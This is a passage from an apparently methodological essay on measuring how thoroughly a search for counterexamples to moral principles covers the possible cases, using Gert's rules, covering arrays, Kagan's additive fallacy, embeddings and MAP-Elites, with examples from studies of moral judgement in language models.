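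In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a set of 300 scenarios from three of Gert's ten rules, those against killing, deceiving and breaking the law. They chose six actions (euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest) and produced 50 variants of each with GPT-4 and manual rewriting. The scenarios cover all six actions but only 30% of Gert's rules, and none of the actions is breaking a promise. Using many variants of a few actions makes sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to study how context changes people's judgement of a given action.

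Gert's way of finding relevant facts is part of a two-step procedure for deciding whether someone may break a rule, which he explains in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* (2011). You first describe the violation using only its morally relevant features. You then estimate what would happen if everyone knew that violations of this kind were allowed, and compare that with what would happen if everyone knew they were not. Informed, impartial and rational people would all be willing to allow some violations, and none of them would be willing to allow certain others. They would disagree about the rest, and Gert thought that some of these disagreements have no solution.

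The first step is the useful one for coverage. Hallgarth (2003), in *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics*, quotes Gert's definition of a morally relevant fact. Roughly, a fact is morally relevant if changing it could change whether some impartial rational person would publicly allow the violation. The colour of Maya's car is not morally relevant by this definition. The definition resembles the test in MC/DC, where a condition has to change the outcome on its own.

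Gert wrote ten questions to help people find these features, and Hallgarth lists them in full. The table below paraphrases the questions and gives plausible answers for Maya, who would rather sleep, and for Daniel, who never takes the robber his fifty dollars.

| Gert's question | Maya | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which moral rule does the act break? | keeping promises | keeping promises |
| 2. What harms does the act cause, avoid and prevent? | Tom may miss his flight | the robber goes without the money, and Daniel avoids losing it |
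| 3. What are the relevant wishes and beliefs of the person on the receiving end? | Tom wants the lift and expects it | the robber wants the money |
| 4. Does the relationship give the agent a duty to break rules towards that person without consent, as a parent may have? | no | no |
| 5. What benefits does the act promote? | more sleep | none |
| 6. Does the act prevent that person from breaking a moral rule without a strong justification? | no | arguably, since the robber can't finish the robbery |
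| 7. Is the agent acting because that person has already broken a moral rule without a strong justification? | no | yes, if the threat is why he stays away |
| 8. Is there a preferable alternative? | yes, driving Tom | probably not |
| 9. Is the violation intentional, or only something the agent knows will happen? | only known | intentional |
| 10. Is this an emergency that nobody would plan to be in? | no | not any more |

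Unlike Ross's duties, these questions separate Daniel from Maya by features related to the robbery, mainly in rows 6 and 7, which concern wrongdoing by the promisee. The separation is fragile because Hallgarth explains question 7 in terms of punishment, and Daniel isn't punishing anyone, so a strict coder could answer "no". The questions also focus on the moment when someone breaks the rule, and Daniel was in an emergency when he made the promise but safe when he broke it. Hallgarth discusses duress separately, as an excuse, but his example is a man who, unlike Daniel, is under threat when he breaks the rule. The man embezzles money because someone is threatening to kill his family.

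Even with a generous coder, Daniel's case is still a duplicate on question 7 if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", because the search has covered both before anyone thinks of him. The answer is already "yes" in the MC/DC case where Maya stays in bed because Tom lied about a funeral, since Tom broke the rule against deception.

Finer values would fix this. We can ask which of Gert's ten rules the promisee broke, if any, instead of just whether the promisee broke one. That gives 11 values, counting "none". The five MC/DC cases cover two of them, "none" and "deceiving", which is 18%. One of the nine gaps is "depriving of freedom". To fill it, a searcher has to imagine a promisee who got a promise, or responded to one, by taking away someone's freedom, and a gun or a locked door would come to mind fairly soon. This is the first method so far that would lead to Daniel without luck,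 and it requires both a list of rules and a list of questions.

Gert's ten questions also have gaps. For example, none of them covers past kindness. Suppose Tom once spent a month nursing Maya through an illness. Most people would think this makes it worse for her to leave him without a lift, and a coder using Ross's list would record it under gratitude. A searcher does better to borrow from several lists than to choose one. She can use duties and values to think of what might matter, then turn each idea into a factual question that a coder can answer.

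According to Hallgarth, Gert added the question about emergencies to his list after serving on hospital ethics committees, to account for decisions such as which of many injured people to treat first. Gert did not claim that the ten questions were the only ones.

A newer approach derives the features from people's judgements. Morlat and colleagues asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about the action in their scenarios. A program grouped scenarios in which people had judged the same action similarly. A language model then looked for features that the scenarios in one group shared and the others lacked, and wrote each as a yes/no statement. With these features, the system predicted the majority's judgement about 60% of the time, against about 30% when the researchers asked the language models directly for a judgement. They tested only open models, two of them small, so the comparison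 is weak evidence about what the best current models could do.

Features found this way come with some evidence that they are connected to verdicts, which Ross's and Gert's lists lack. But the connection may be accidental. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night, and 59% of the responses supported him. The system recorded "late at night" and "rural barn" among the scenario's features. Darkness might matter, because it makes a mistake about the stranger more excusable. It's hard to see why the barn itself would matter, but it could be correlated with verdicts because farmers in stories tend to shoot intruders near barns.

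### Whether coders agree

The same scenario shows how labels go wrong. The system also recorded "armed attacker" as present, although the only weapon there is the farmer's. The model may have treated the stranger as armed or the farmer as the attacker. A second coder could easily have answered "no".

Simple percentages can hide a lot of disagreement about rare features. Suppose two coders check 100 promise cases for emergencies. Each finds five, but only one case is on both lists. They agree on that case and on the 91 that neither marked, so their agreement is 92%. That sounds excellent, but they would have agreed on about 90.5% of the cases if each had picked five at random. *Cohen's kappa* is a common correction for this:

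$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two coders, kappa is $(0.92 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about 0.16.

Coverage is unusually sensitive to labeling errors, because one case is enough to cover a value. Suppose a program labels the 10,000 missed lunches and gets 98.8% of them right, leaving about 120 mislabeled. If even one of these is labeled "threat", the search counts as having covered threats, although none of the cases involves one. A searcher can guard against this by having a second coder check every case that is the only one to cover some value.

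In Huang and colleagues' study, human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the extracted values as accurate descriptions of a conversation. This check is useful, but it doesn't measure whether two coders working separately would choose the same labels. With 3,307 labels to choose from, one coder might write "honesty" and another "transparency" for the same reply, and a reviewer could accept both. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find values such as helpfulness in its own conversations, because its training emphasised them.

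Morlat and colleagues measured something closer to agreement. They had three language models summarise the action in each scenario, grouped the summaries by similarity, and compared the groups with the six actions they had built the scenarios from. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for random ones. With the best overall prompt, the models scored 0.75, 0.79 and 0.87. Other prompts for the same summary did noticeably worse. The test was also fairly easy, since each scenario was a variation on one of six quite different actions.

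Clifford and colleagues avoided much of the problem in the Moral Foundations Vignettes by asking people which foundation each vignette violated and keeping those that most people classified as intended. Coders should therefore agree fairly well on these vignettes, but they may not agree as well on Maya's and Daniel's cases, which nobody chose for being easy to classify.

Some disagreements would remain however careful people were. Gert (2010), in *Moral Disagreement Concerning Abortion*, asks whether wearing a wig counts as deception, or saying "So pleased to see you" when you aren't. People also disagree about when stopping life-preserving treatment counts as killing. Gert thought that the answers often depend on a society's conventions, and that there may be no single right answer where the conventions are unsettled. He said the same about whether a situation is an emergency.

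A searcher can still get consistent labels by writing a rule for the coders, for example that wigs and polite greetings don't count as deception. But she should keep a few of the excluded cases in the search. If someone promises to marry a man and calls it off on discovering that he wears a wig, whether the deception exception applies depends on whether wearing a wig is deception, and the coding rule only stipulated an answer to that.

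## Counting combinations of features

A counterexample may need two features together. In the *Republic*, the man who asks for his weapon back is a counterexample to Cephalus's account of justice only because he has gone mad and the thing he lent is a weapon. Returning a madman's cloak would be harmless, and so would returning a sane man's sword. A search could include a madman in one case and a weapon in another, score 100% on both features, and never try a madman asking for a weapon. Counting combinations of values, instead of single values, would show that this case is missing.

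### Cells and smaller combinations

A *cell* is a combination of one value from each listed dimension. *Cell coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least one tested case. The promise principle's four yes/no conditions make 16 cells. The five cases about Maya and Tom that satisfied MC/DC fall into five different cells, so their cell coverage is 31%.

As the lists get longer, covering every cell soon becomes impractical. Suppose a searcher lists ten dimensions for promises, each with three values. Pressure on the promiser might be none, nagging or a threat of violence, and the promise might be days, years or decades old. The ten dimensions make $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ cells. Judging one case from each cell would take 123 days at one case a minute, eight hours a day.

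A less demanding measure is *t-way coverage*, the share of all value combinations of any $t$ dimensions that appear in at least one tested case. For $k$ dimensions with $v$ values each, the number of combinations is

$$C(k,t)\cdot v^t, \qquad C(k,t) = \frac{k!}{t!\,(k-t)!}$$

Here $C(k,t)$ is the number of ways to choose $t$ dimensions from $k$. Ten dimensions with three values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 405 pairwise combinations. One of them is a threat of violence combined with a promise decades old. There are 120 ways to choose three dimensions, with 27 combinations each, which makes 3,240 three-way combinations. When $t$ is 1, the measure counts single values, and when $t$ equals $k$, it is cell coverage.

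Each case has a value on all ten dimensions, so it includes one combination of values for each of the 45 pairs of dimensions. It therefore covers 45 of the 405 pairwise combinations, or 11%, but only one of the 59,049 cells.

The five Maya cases cover 18 of the 24 pairwise combinations of their four conditions, or 75%. Three of the six missing combinations are pairs of exceptions, such as release and deception. The other three combine an exception with a kept promise, as when Tom tells Maya not to bother and she drives him anyway.

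### Packing combinations into few cases

A *covering array* is a table that fits many combinations of values into few cases. Each column is a dimension, and each row specifies a case. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) defines it by the condition that, for any $t$ columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row.

The following array covers all pairs for four dimensions of a broken promise. A "minor lie" is one that helped win the promise but wasn't decisive.

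| Case | Release | Harm from keeping the promise | Deception | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | slight | minor lie | nagging |
| 3 | none | serious | decisive lie | threat |
| 4 | conditional | none | minor lie | threat |
| 5 | conditional | slight | decisive lie | none |
| 6 | conditional | serious | none | nagging |
| 7 | outright | none | decisive lie | nagging |
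| 8 | outright | slight | none | threat |
| 9 | outright | serious | minor lie | none |

Every pair of columns contains all nine combinations of their values. There are 54 pairwise combinations and each case covers six, so nine cases are just enough, with no repeats. Someone still has to turn each row into a story. In case 8, for example, a robber might force a man to promise him money, then phone the next day to release the man from the promise before he breaks it.

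Larger arrays can't avoid repeats entirely, but they remain small. The table below gives the figures for ten three-valued dimensions.

| $t$ | Combinations | Covered by one case | Number of cases that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 405 | 45 | 14 |
| 3 | 3,240 | 120 | 45 |
| 4 | 17,010 | 210 | 183 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 | 59,049 |

The 14 is the smallest possible number, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019). The 45 and 183 come from deleting the extra columns of slightly wider arrays that Colbourn and colleagues built, and smaller arrays may exist. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that nobody knows the optimal size in general. A searcher hardly needs to know it, since free software can produce arrays that are good enough.

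The 14 cases have 100% pairwise coverage but only 0.02% cell coverage. They cover at most 52% of the three-way combinations, because 14 cases contain only 1,680 of them even if none repeats. A report of "100% coverage" is therefore of little use without the value of $t$.

Some combinations are impossible. For example, a promisee who died before the promise fell due can't release the promiser on the due date. The searcher should remove such combinations from the total, or the search can never reach full coverage. But she shouldn't call a combination impossible just because it is strange, since many of the best-known counterexamples in ethics are strange.

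### How many conditions a failure needs

Pairwise coverage would be enough if no counterexample needed more than two features. Software engineers have studied the corresponding question about bugs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, and compared the results with earlier studies. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

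One of those studies covered 342 recalls of medical devices, of which 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws in those 109, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs worked less well on the planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it caught over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn and colleagues found that failures across all the software they reviewed involved at most four to six conditions. They recommended choosing $t$ between 4 and 6, depending on how reliable the software has to be.

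An early NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* now states that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. But these reports include only failures that somebody noticed, and a bug that needs nine conditions might go untriggered for years. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers this concern with several studies in which 4-way to 6-way coverage found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though it adds that there is no guarantee.

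Ethics has no archive of failure reports to count. Famous counterexamples tend to be simple, but philosophers choose cases that readers can grasp quickly, so a counterexample with seven essential details may never have become famous. Counting the conditions that a known counterexample depends on is more informative.

Daniel promised a robber fifty dollars at gunpoint and never paid. His case involves a threat but no release, harm or deception. The array above has no row with that combination, although it covers every pair of values. Three of its nine cases involve a threat, but at least one of the principle's written exceptions also applies to each. Case 3 has a serious harm and a lie, case 4 has a lie, and case 8 has a release. The principle therefore permits breaking the promise in all three, and most people would agree, so the search finds no counterexample.

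Testers call this *masking*, because the exceptions already in the principle hide the missing one. A case exposes the missing exception only if it includes a threat but no release, serious harm or deception. Those are four conditions, so only 4-way coverage guarantees such a case. A pairwise array might include one by luck, and the chance would have been two in nine if the searcher had assigned the three values in each column at random.

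In general, if a principle of this form lists $m$ exceptions and omits one, a counterexample must have all $m$ switched off and the missing one switched on, so the searcher needs $t = m + 1$. Each added exception makes the next omission harder for a covering array to find. A principle with nine exceptions would need 10-way coverage, far more than the software evidence would suggest.

A much smaller search can find Daniel. It starts with a plain breach, in which no exception applies and every other dimension has its most ordinary value, and then changes one dimension at a time. For ten three-valued dimensions this takes 21 cases, the plain breach and two variations for each dimension. These cases cover only 225 of the 405 pairs of values, or 56%, but one of them is a plain breach with a threat, the counterexample that a search with full pairwise coverage can miss.

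Language models often write cases of this sort anyway. Adding a threat to any of the 10,000 missed lunches would have produced a case like Daniel's. The count that matters in practice is how many of a counterexample's conditions the generator doesn't produce by default.

But this design would have missed the madman's weapon. A searcher who starts with a sane man's cloak and changes one feature gets either a madman's cloak or a sane man's weapon, and both should be returned to their owner. We can rely on the 21 cases only if a feature's effect on a plain case predicts its effect on all other cases.

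### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often rely on that assumption when they argue from a pair of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a classic example by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

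Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the inference. With its hidden premise written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor has genuine moral relevance, any two cases that differ only in that factor differ in moral status.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die has no moral relevance in itself.

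Someone can accept the first two premises and reject the third. According to Kagan, the third depends on what he calls the Additive Assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of the separate positive and negative effects of each factor. If a factor adds the same amount to every case, one well-matched pair of cases is enough to measure it. Without the assumption, the pair shows only what the factor does in combination with the other factors those two cases share.

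The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of his objections. First, someone could describe another equally well-matched pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. The same form of argument would then prove the opposite conclusion, that killing is worse, so the form must be invalid. Second, it is unclear why the factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function.

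The promise principle is a good example of multiplication. Let $B$ (breach), $R$ (release), $H$ (serious harm) and $D$ (deception) each be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{Wrong} = B \times (1-R) \times (1-H) \times (1-D)$$

Suppose Tom has released Maya, so $R = 1$. Then the product is 0 whether or not she breaks the promise. Someone who looked only at this pair of cases would conclude that breaking a promise makes no moral difference, even though it determines the product when Tom has not released her.

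Kagan's point counts against generalizing too far from any single comparison, including one where the added feature makes a difference. If adding a threat to a plain breach changes the verdict, that shows only how a threat affects a plain breach. We need a separate case to test whether a threat still matters when Daniel later writes to the robber, from safety, to confirm that he will pay.

### Features that switch other features on and off

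Some philosophers go further and deny that a feature has a fixed moral weight. According to *holism about reasons*, a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy, the view's best-known defender, distinguishes several roles that a feature can play. A *favourer* is a reason for doing something. An *enabler* is not itself a reason, but another feature cannot be a reason without it. A *disabler* stops another feature from being a reason, and an *intensifier* makes an existing reason stronger.

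Dancy's example of an enabler is that a promise was not given under duress. The promise is the reason to act, and the absence of duress allows it to be one. On this view the robber's gun is a disabler, because it stops Daniel's promise from being a reason and so leaves him nothing to weigh. When Maya stays with her sick baby, her promise to Tom is still a reason, but the baby's illness outweighs it. That would explain why Maya should apologise to Tom and Daniel owes the robber no apology.

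Dancy's example of an intensifier is a case where someone needs help and only one other person is around. The need is the reason to help. Being the only other person around strengthens that reason but isn't a second one.

These roles affect the choice of $t$. A disabler does nothing in a case that lacks the feature it disables, so a search has to include both, and $t$ must be at least 2. Daniel's letter from safety would be a third feature, which might undo the effect of the threat. A search would need $t = 3$ to be sure of including all three together. Holism sets no limit on the length of such chains. A thorough holist should think that no $t$ below the full number of dimensions is safe in principle, and may doubt that even the full number is enough, since a feature missing from the list could disable any of the others.

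Even so, holism is only the view that a reason can change with its context. It doesn't imply that this happens often or that it takes many features. A holist could consistently expect nearly every counterexample to a principle about promises to depend on a combination of at most three or four features, as most software failures do.

### Replies from those who defend additivity

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, sets out the additive model precisely before attacking it. Each factor $x_i$ is 1 if it obtains and −1 if it doesn't, and each has a weight $w_i$. A person ought to do something, in the sense of being permitted to, if the sum of all the $w_i x_i$ is above zero. (On another version, exactly zero is also enough.)

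If this model is right, a searcher studying ten yes/no features needs to learn only ten weights, rather than a separate verdict for each of the 1,024 cells. If people could report how strong each reason was, she could measure the weights one at a time and calculate the verdicts for the other cells.

But people mostly report verdicts, which depend on whether the sum crosses a threshold. Suppose the drive would give Maya a mild headache, and Tom's sister would happily take him instead. Neither fact alone seems to excuse Maya, but the two together might. This is consistent with additivity, since two small reasons can add up to enough to excuse her. A search that changes one feature at a time would still miss the change in verdict. So even a defender of additivity needs a $t$ as large as the number of small reasons needed to change a verdict.

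There are also patterns that no set of weights can produce. In one of Keeling's examples, a bomb will destroy all life on Earth if a switch in London and a switch in Chicago are in opposite positions. Both switches are up now, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one. We should panic only if exactly one villain gets past the guards. The sum must be negative when both get through, which requires $w_1 + w_2 < 0$, and negative when neither does, which requires $-w_1 - w_2 < 0$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 < 0$, so no weights will work.

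Additivists can reply that the example picks the wrong reasons. We should panic because the bomb will go off, and the villains' progress matters only because it affects whether that happens. If we describe the situation by its ultimate reasons, the interaction disappears. Keeling grants that this reply is not obviously ad hoc.

The reply also matters in practice for coverage, because a searcher can often lower $t$ by choosing better dimensions. If "Will the bomb go off?" is a single dimension, testing both of its values is enough. Likewise, the madman's weapon would be a one-feature counterexample if one dimension were "Is the thing dangerous in its owner's hands?"

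Combining features into one works less well for Daniel. A searcher could replace release, deception and threats with the single question of whether a valid promise binds him. $t$ would then fall from 4 only to 2, because she would still have to rule out serious harm. But to answer the new question, coders would have to decide whether a forced promise is valid, so they would still have to work out the interaction that the new label hides.

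Keeling's main objection is that the model can't handle two simpler kinds of case together: those where either of two reasons is enough to justify an act, and those where both are needed. When two equal reasons point the same way and only one obtains, the model's sum is exactly zero. A rule that permits the act at zero gets only the first kind of case right, and a rule that requires more than zero gets only the second kind right. Unequal weights don't solve the problem, and Keeling argues that no plausible modification of the model does either.

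Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends additivity differently, arguing that Kagan's target is a careless version of it. The careless version holds that the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y, which mistakenly counts overlapping parts twice. If Y is X, for example, the value of X must be twice itself, so everything has a value of zero.

Brown's corrected version adds the value of X to the value of "if X, then Y", which doesn't overlap with X. Unlike the careless version, it allows interactions such as the one in a view Brown takes from Kant, on which happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. The corrected version can fit this view because "if she is virtuous, she is happy" can have a different value from "if she is vicious, she is happy".

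This saves additivity but does not shorten the search. Brown's system has as many smallest parts as complete cases, so the values of the parts can be adjusted to fit almost any values for the whole cases. For the list of ten dimensions, that means 59,049 separate numbers. To test fewer cases, an additivist needs the stronger claim that simple features, such as a threat or a lie, make the same contribution everywhere, a claim Kagan attacks.

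None of these views gives a searcher a value for $t$, but she could borrow an empirical approach from Kuhn and colleagues. They suggest that if a long record of failures in one type of program never shows more than four interacting conditions, testing all five-way combinations is a sensible goal. Whenever the searcher finds a counterexample, she can restore its features to their ordinary values one at a time, see which ones the counterexample depends on, and record how many there are. Until she has a long record of these counts, it makes sense to run both designs. The 21 single changes and an array of 183 cases covering all four-way combinations come to about 200 cases, which a language model can write in minutes and a few people can judge in a day or two.

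### Crossing moral factors with language models

Some researchers already generate moral cases by crossing factors. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents OffTheRails, a set of dilemmas built from three yes/no factors: whether the harm is a means to some good or a side effect of it, whether it would happen anyway or depends on what the agent does, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it.

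They represented each combination as a small diagram of causes and effects. For each scenario, GPT-4 supplied an action, a good outcome, a harm and another possible cause of the harm. A program then joined these into eight versions of the story, one for each combination of the three factors. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive residents of a popular space. In one version, the city has already ordered construction, so residents will lose the space whatever Noor does. In another, a colleague is about to renovate the park and Noor doesn't stop her. The 50 scenarios, with eight versions each, give 400 dilemmas.

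One hundred people and two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, judged 80 of the dilemmas. Both the people and the models found harm less permissible when it was a means to an end and when the agent could have avoided it. Whether the agent acted or failed to act had no clear effect on their judgments.

The design covers every combination of factors, but the regression that Fränken and colleagues describe has one term for each factor and none for combinations. It estimates each factor's average effect across the eight versions, so it would not show that, say, using harm as a means matters only when the harm is avoidable. Someone looking for counterexamples should read the eight verdicts separately.

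Varying a single factor was also hard. In the versions where Noor fails to act, someone else has to cause the harm, so these versions add a second agent as well as an omission. Fränken and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason they did not find the expected difference between acting and failing to act. They also left out severe harms when they collected the judgements, because earlier work had found that severe harms can overshadow the other factors, much as a written exception hides a missing one.

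Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used a far longer list, the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had extracted from conversations with Claude. They were testing model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one example, an internet company asks whether it should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. For each pair they also generated two variants in which the user leans towards one of the values. After they removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

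The number of possible pairs is $C(3307, 2)$, or about 5.47 million, so the sample includes at most 2.7% of them. This share is low partly because the list divides values so finely. The 3,307 values fall into 266 groups, which form only 35,245 pairs. If the groups were equal in size, 150,000 random draws would reach about 98% of those pairs. The 98% figure is more informative for a searcher who thinks that "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" behave alike. Neither figure covers conflicts among three values, and the full list contains about six billion possible triples.

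The gaps in the sample are also partly systematic. Models refused to write many of the riskier scenarios, so Zhang and colleagues warn that genuine biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented. Researchers whose generator refuses certain subjects should report which combinations are missing as a result.

Zhang and colleagues gave the requests to twelve models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. The models came out between March 2024 and July 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value in each scenario, from 0 for a response that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and then scored the responses. The disagreement score for a scenario $x$ and a set of models $M$ is

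$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{STD}\left(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\right)$$

where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$ and STD is the standard deviation. The formula takes whichever of the two values divides the models more. If six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold the researchers used for high disagreement.

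They then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models voted on whether each response complied, and a response fell short if the majority called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models fell short in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of these scenarios exposed conflicts in the specification itself. For example, when a user asks for risky information that has legitimate research uses, refusing conflicts with the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering conflicts with the safety rules. Disagreement between models can therefore point a searcher to combinations worth examining.

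The three judges agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42, and each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. If one judge's objection had been enough to count against a response, the 9.7% rate would have been 49.4%. The rise with disagreement seems reliable, but the exact rates depend heavily on who judges and how their votes are combined.

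ConflictScope, a system that Andy Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, also generates conflicts between pairs of values, but the user supplies the list of values. It ranks them by how often a model's responses favour them. Ten values form only 45 pairs, so a searcher with a short list could write dozens of scenarios for every pair and see whether the same value wins each time. If honesty beats kindness in some scenarios and loses in others, a feature outside the list probably affects which value wins.

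## Measuring distance between cases

Every measure so far has depended on a list of clauses, features or values. A searcher could try to avoid a list by measuring how far apart the cases are as texts. If every case in a large pool is close to one she has already tested, she has covered the pool. She doesn't need to write down that threats matter, because a story about a gunman already reads quite differently from one about a missed lunch.

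### Embeddings and the covering radius

A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that act as coordinates for a text, placing similar texts close together. A language model computes these numbers after learning from a large amount of writing which words and sentences appear in similar contexts. The embedding model used in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) gives each text 4,096 coordinates, compared with two for a point on a map.

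People usually compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their *cosine similarity*, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, $\cos(u,v)$, is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If we scale every embedding to length 1, the straight-line distance between two of them is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos(u,v))}$, so a similarity of 0.98 means a distance of 0.2.

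The searcher also needs a *reference pool*, a large collection of cases that she could test. The *covering radius* is the largest distance from any case in the pool to its nearest tested case:

$$r(S) = \max_i \, \min_{s \in S} \, d(x_i, x_s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of tested cases, $x_i$ is the embedding of case $i$, and $d$ is the distance. Choosing the $k$ cases that make this radius as small as possible is called the *k-center problem*. Solving it exactly takes too long for a large pool, so people use a *greedy* method. They start with any case and keep adding the one that is farthest from everything chosen so far. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible, as Equilbey (2026) notes in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*

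To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an embedding is a single number. The pool has five cases, and the searcher starts with the missed lunch. The last three columns give each case's distance to the nearest tested case.

| Case | Position | After testing A | After A and E | After A, E and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Missed lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Missed dinner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C. Missed lift to the airport | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
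| D. Unpaid loan | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| E. Daniel and the robber | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Covering radius** | | **12** | **5** | **3** |

The greedy method picks Daniel's case second because it is farthest from the lunch. With two tests, choosing C and E would have given a slightly smaller radius, 4 instead of 5. To turn distances into a percentage, the searcher can pick a cut-off and calculate the share of the pool that lies within that distance of a tested case. After she tests A and E, 60% of the pool lies within a distance of 1.

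This is an advantage over clause coverage, which treated Daniel's case as a duplicate of Maya staying in bed. But the method found Daniel's case only because it was in the pool. If the pool consisted of the 10,000 missed lunches, a handful of tests would give a small radius, and a reader couldn't tell from the radius that the pool was narrow.

In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) used k-center selection to decide which images people should label for training an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues used it to pick varied scenarios for testing model specifications, and stopped when the next scenario was within a distance of 0.4 of one they already had.

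If the radius were small enough, finding no counterexample among the tested cases would guarantee that the pool contains none. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance in the pool between a counterexample and a case that isn't one. A radius below $\Delta$ is small enough, because if no tested case is a counterexample, any counterexample in the pool is at least $\Delta$ from every tested case. This adapts a result that Equilbey proves for labelled images.

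But nobody knows $\Delta$ without first knowing the verdicts, and $\Delta$ may be tiny. In Equilbey's experiments, the greedy method had to select 54% of a pool of 1,297 images of handwritten digits before the radius fell below the corresponding distance. In a second pool, of 2,000 images, it had to select between 88% and 93%, depending on the distance measure. A searcher who had to judge that much of her pool would save little work by using the method.

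Equilbey also found that a small radius was an unreliable sign of a good selection. Choosing images to reduce the *average* distance to the nearest selected image produced more accurate classifiers than random choice on both image pools, while k-center selection sometimes did worse than random choice. K-center selection picked isolated, unusual images, which is a weakness when training a classifier but may help in a search for counterexamples. In the five-point example, testing B and D gives a lower average distance than testing A and E (1.6 instead of 1.8), but it misses Daniel.

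### Keeping the strongest case in each cell

*Quality-diversity search* looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, instead of a single best one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced a widely used version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few dimensions, then divides each dimension into intervals to make a grid. An engineer designing robots might score them by speed and use height and weight as the dimensions.

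The program starts with some random solutions and puts each in its cell. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the solution there, and works out the copy's score and cell. If that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score, the program puts the copy there. It repeats this thousands of times and ends with a map of the best solution found in each cell.

For the promise principle, one dimension could be the pressure on the promiser and another the burden of keeping the promise. Five levels of each would make 25 cells. The score could be the share of judges who reject the principle's verdict. Suppose the search starts with Maya staying in bed, and a language model adds that Tom had nagged her into promising. This fills a new cell, so the search keeps the case and can later change the nagging to blackmail, and then to a threat with a gun. The search that worked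 like a fuzzer discarded such intermediate cases. However, somebody first has to think of pressure as a dimension.

Mouret and Clune define coverage as the share of fillable cells that a search fills. An empty cell may mean that no robot of that height and weight can exist, or that the search failed to find one. In a preliminary experiment with small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled more cells than three other methods. A conventional search for the single best network filled fewer cells than random sampling did. Someone who looks only for the strongest counterexample should expect similarly poor coverage.

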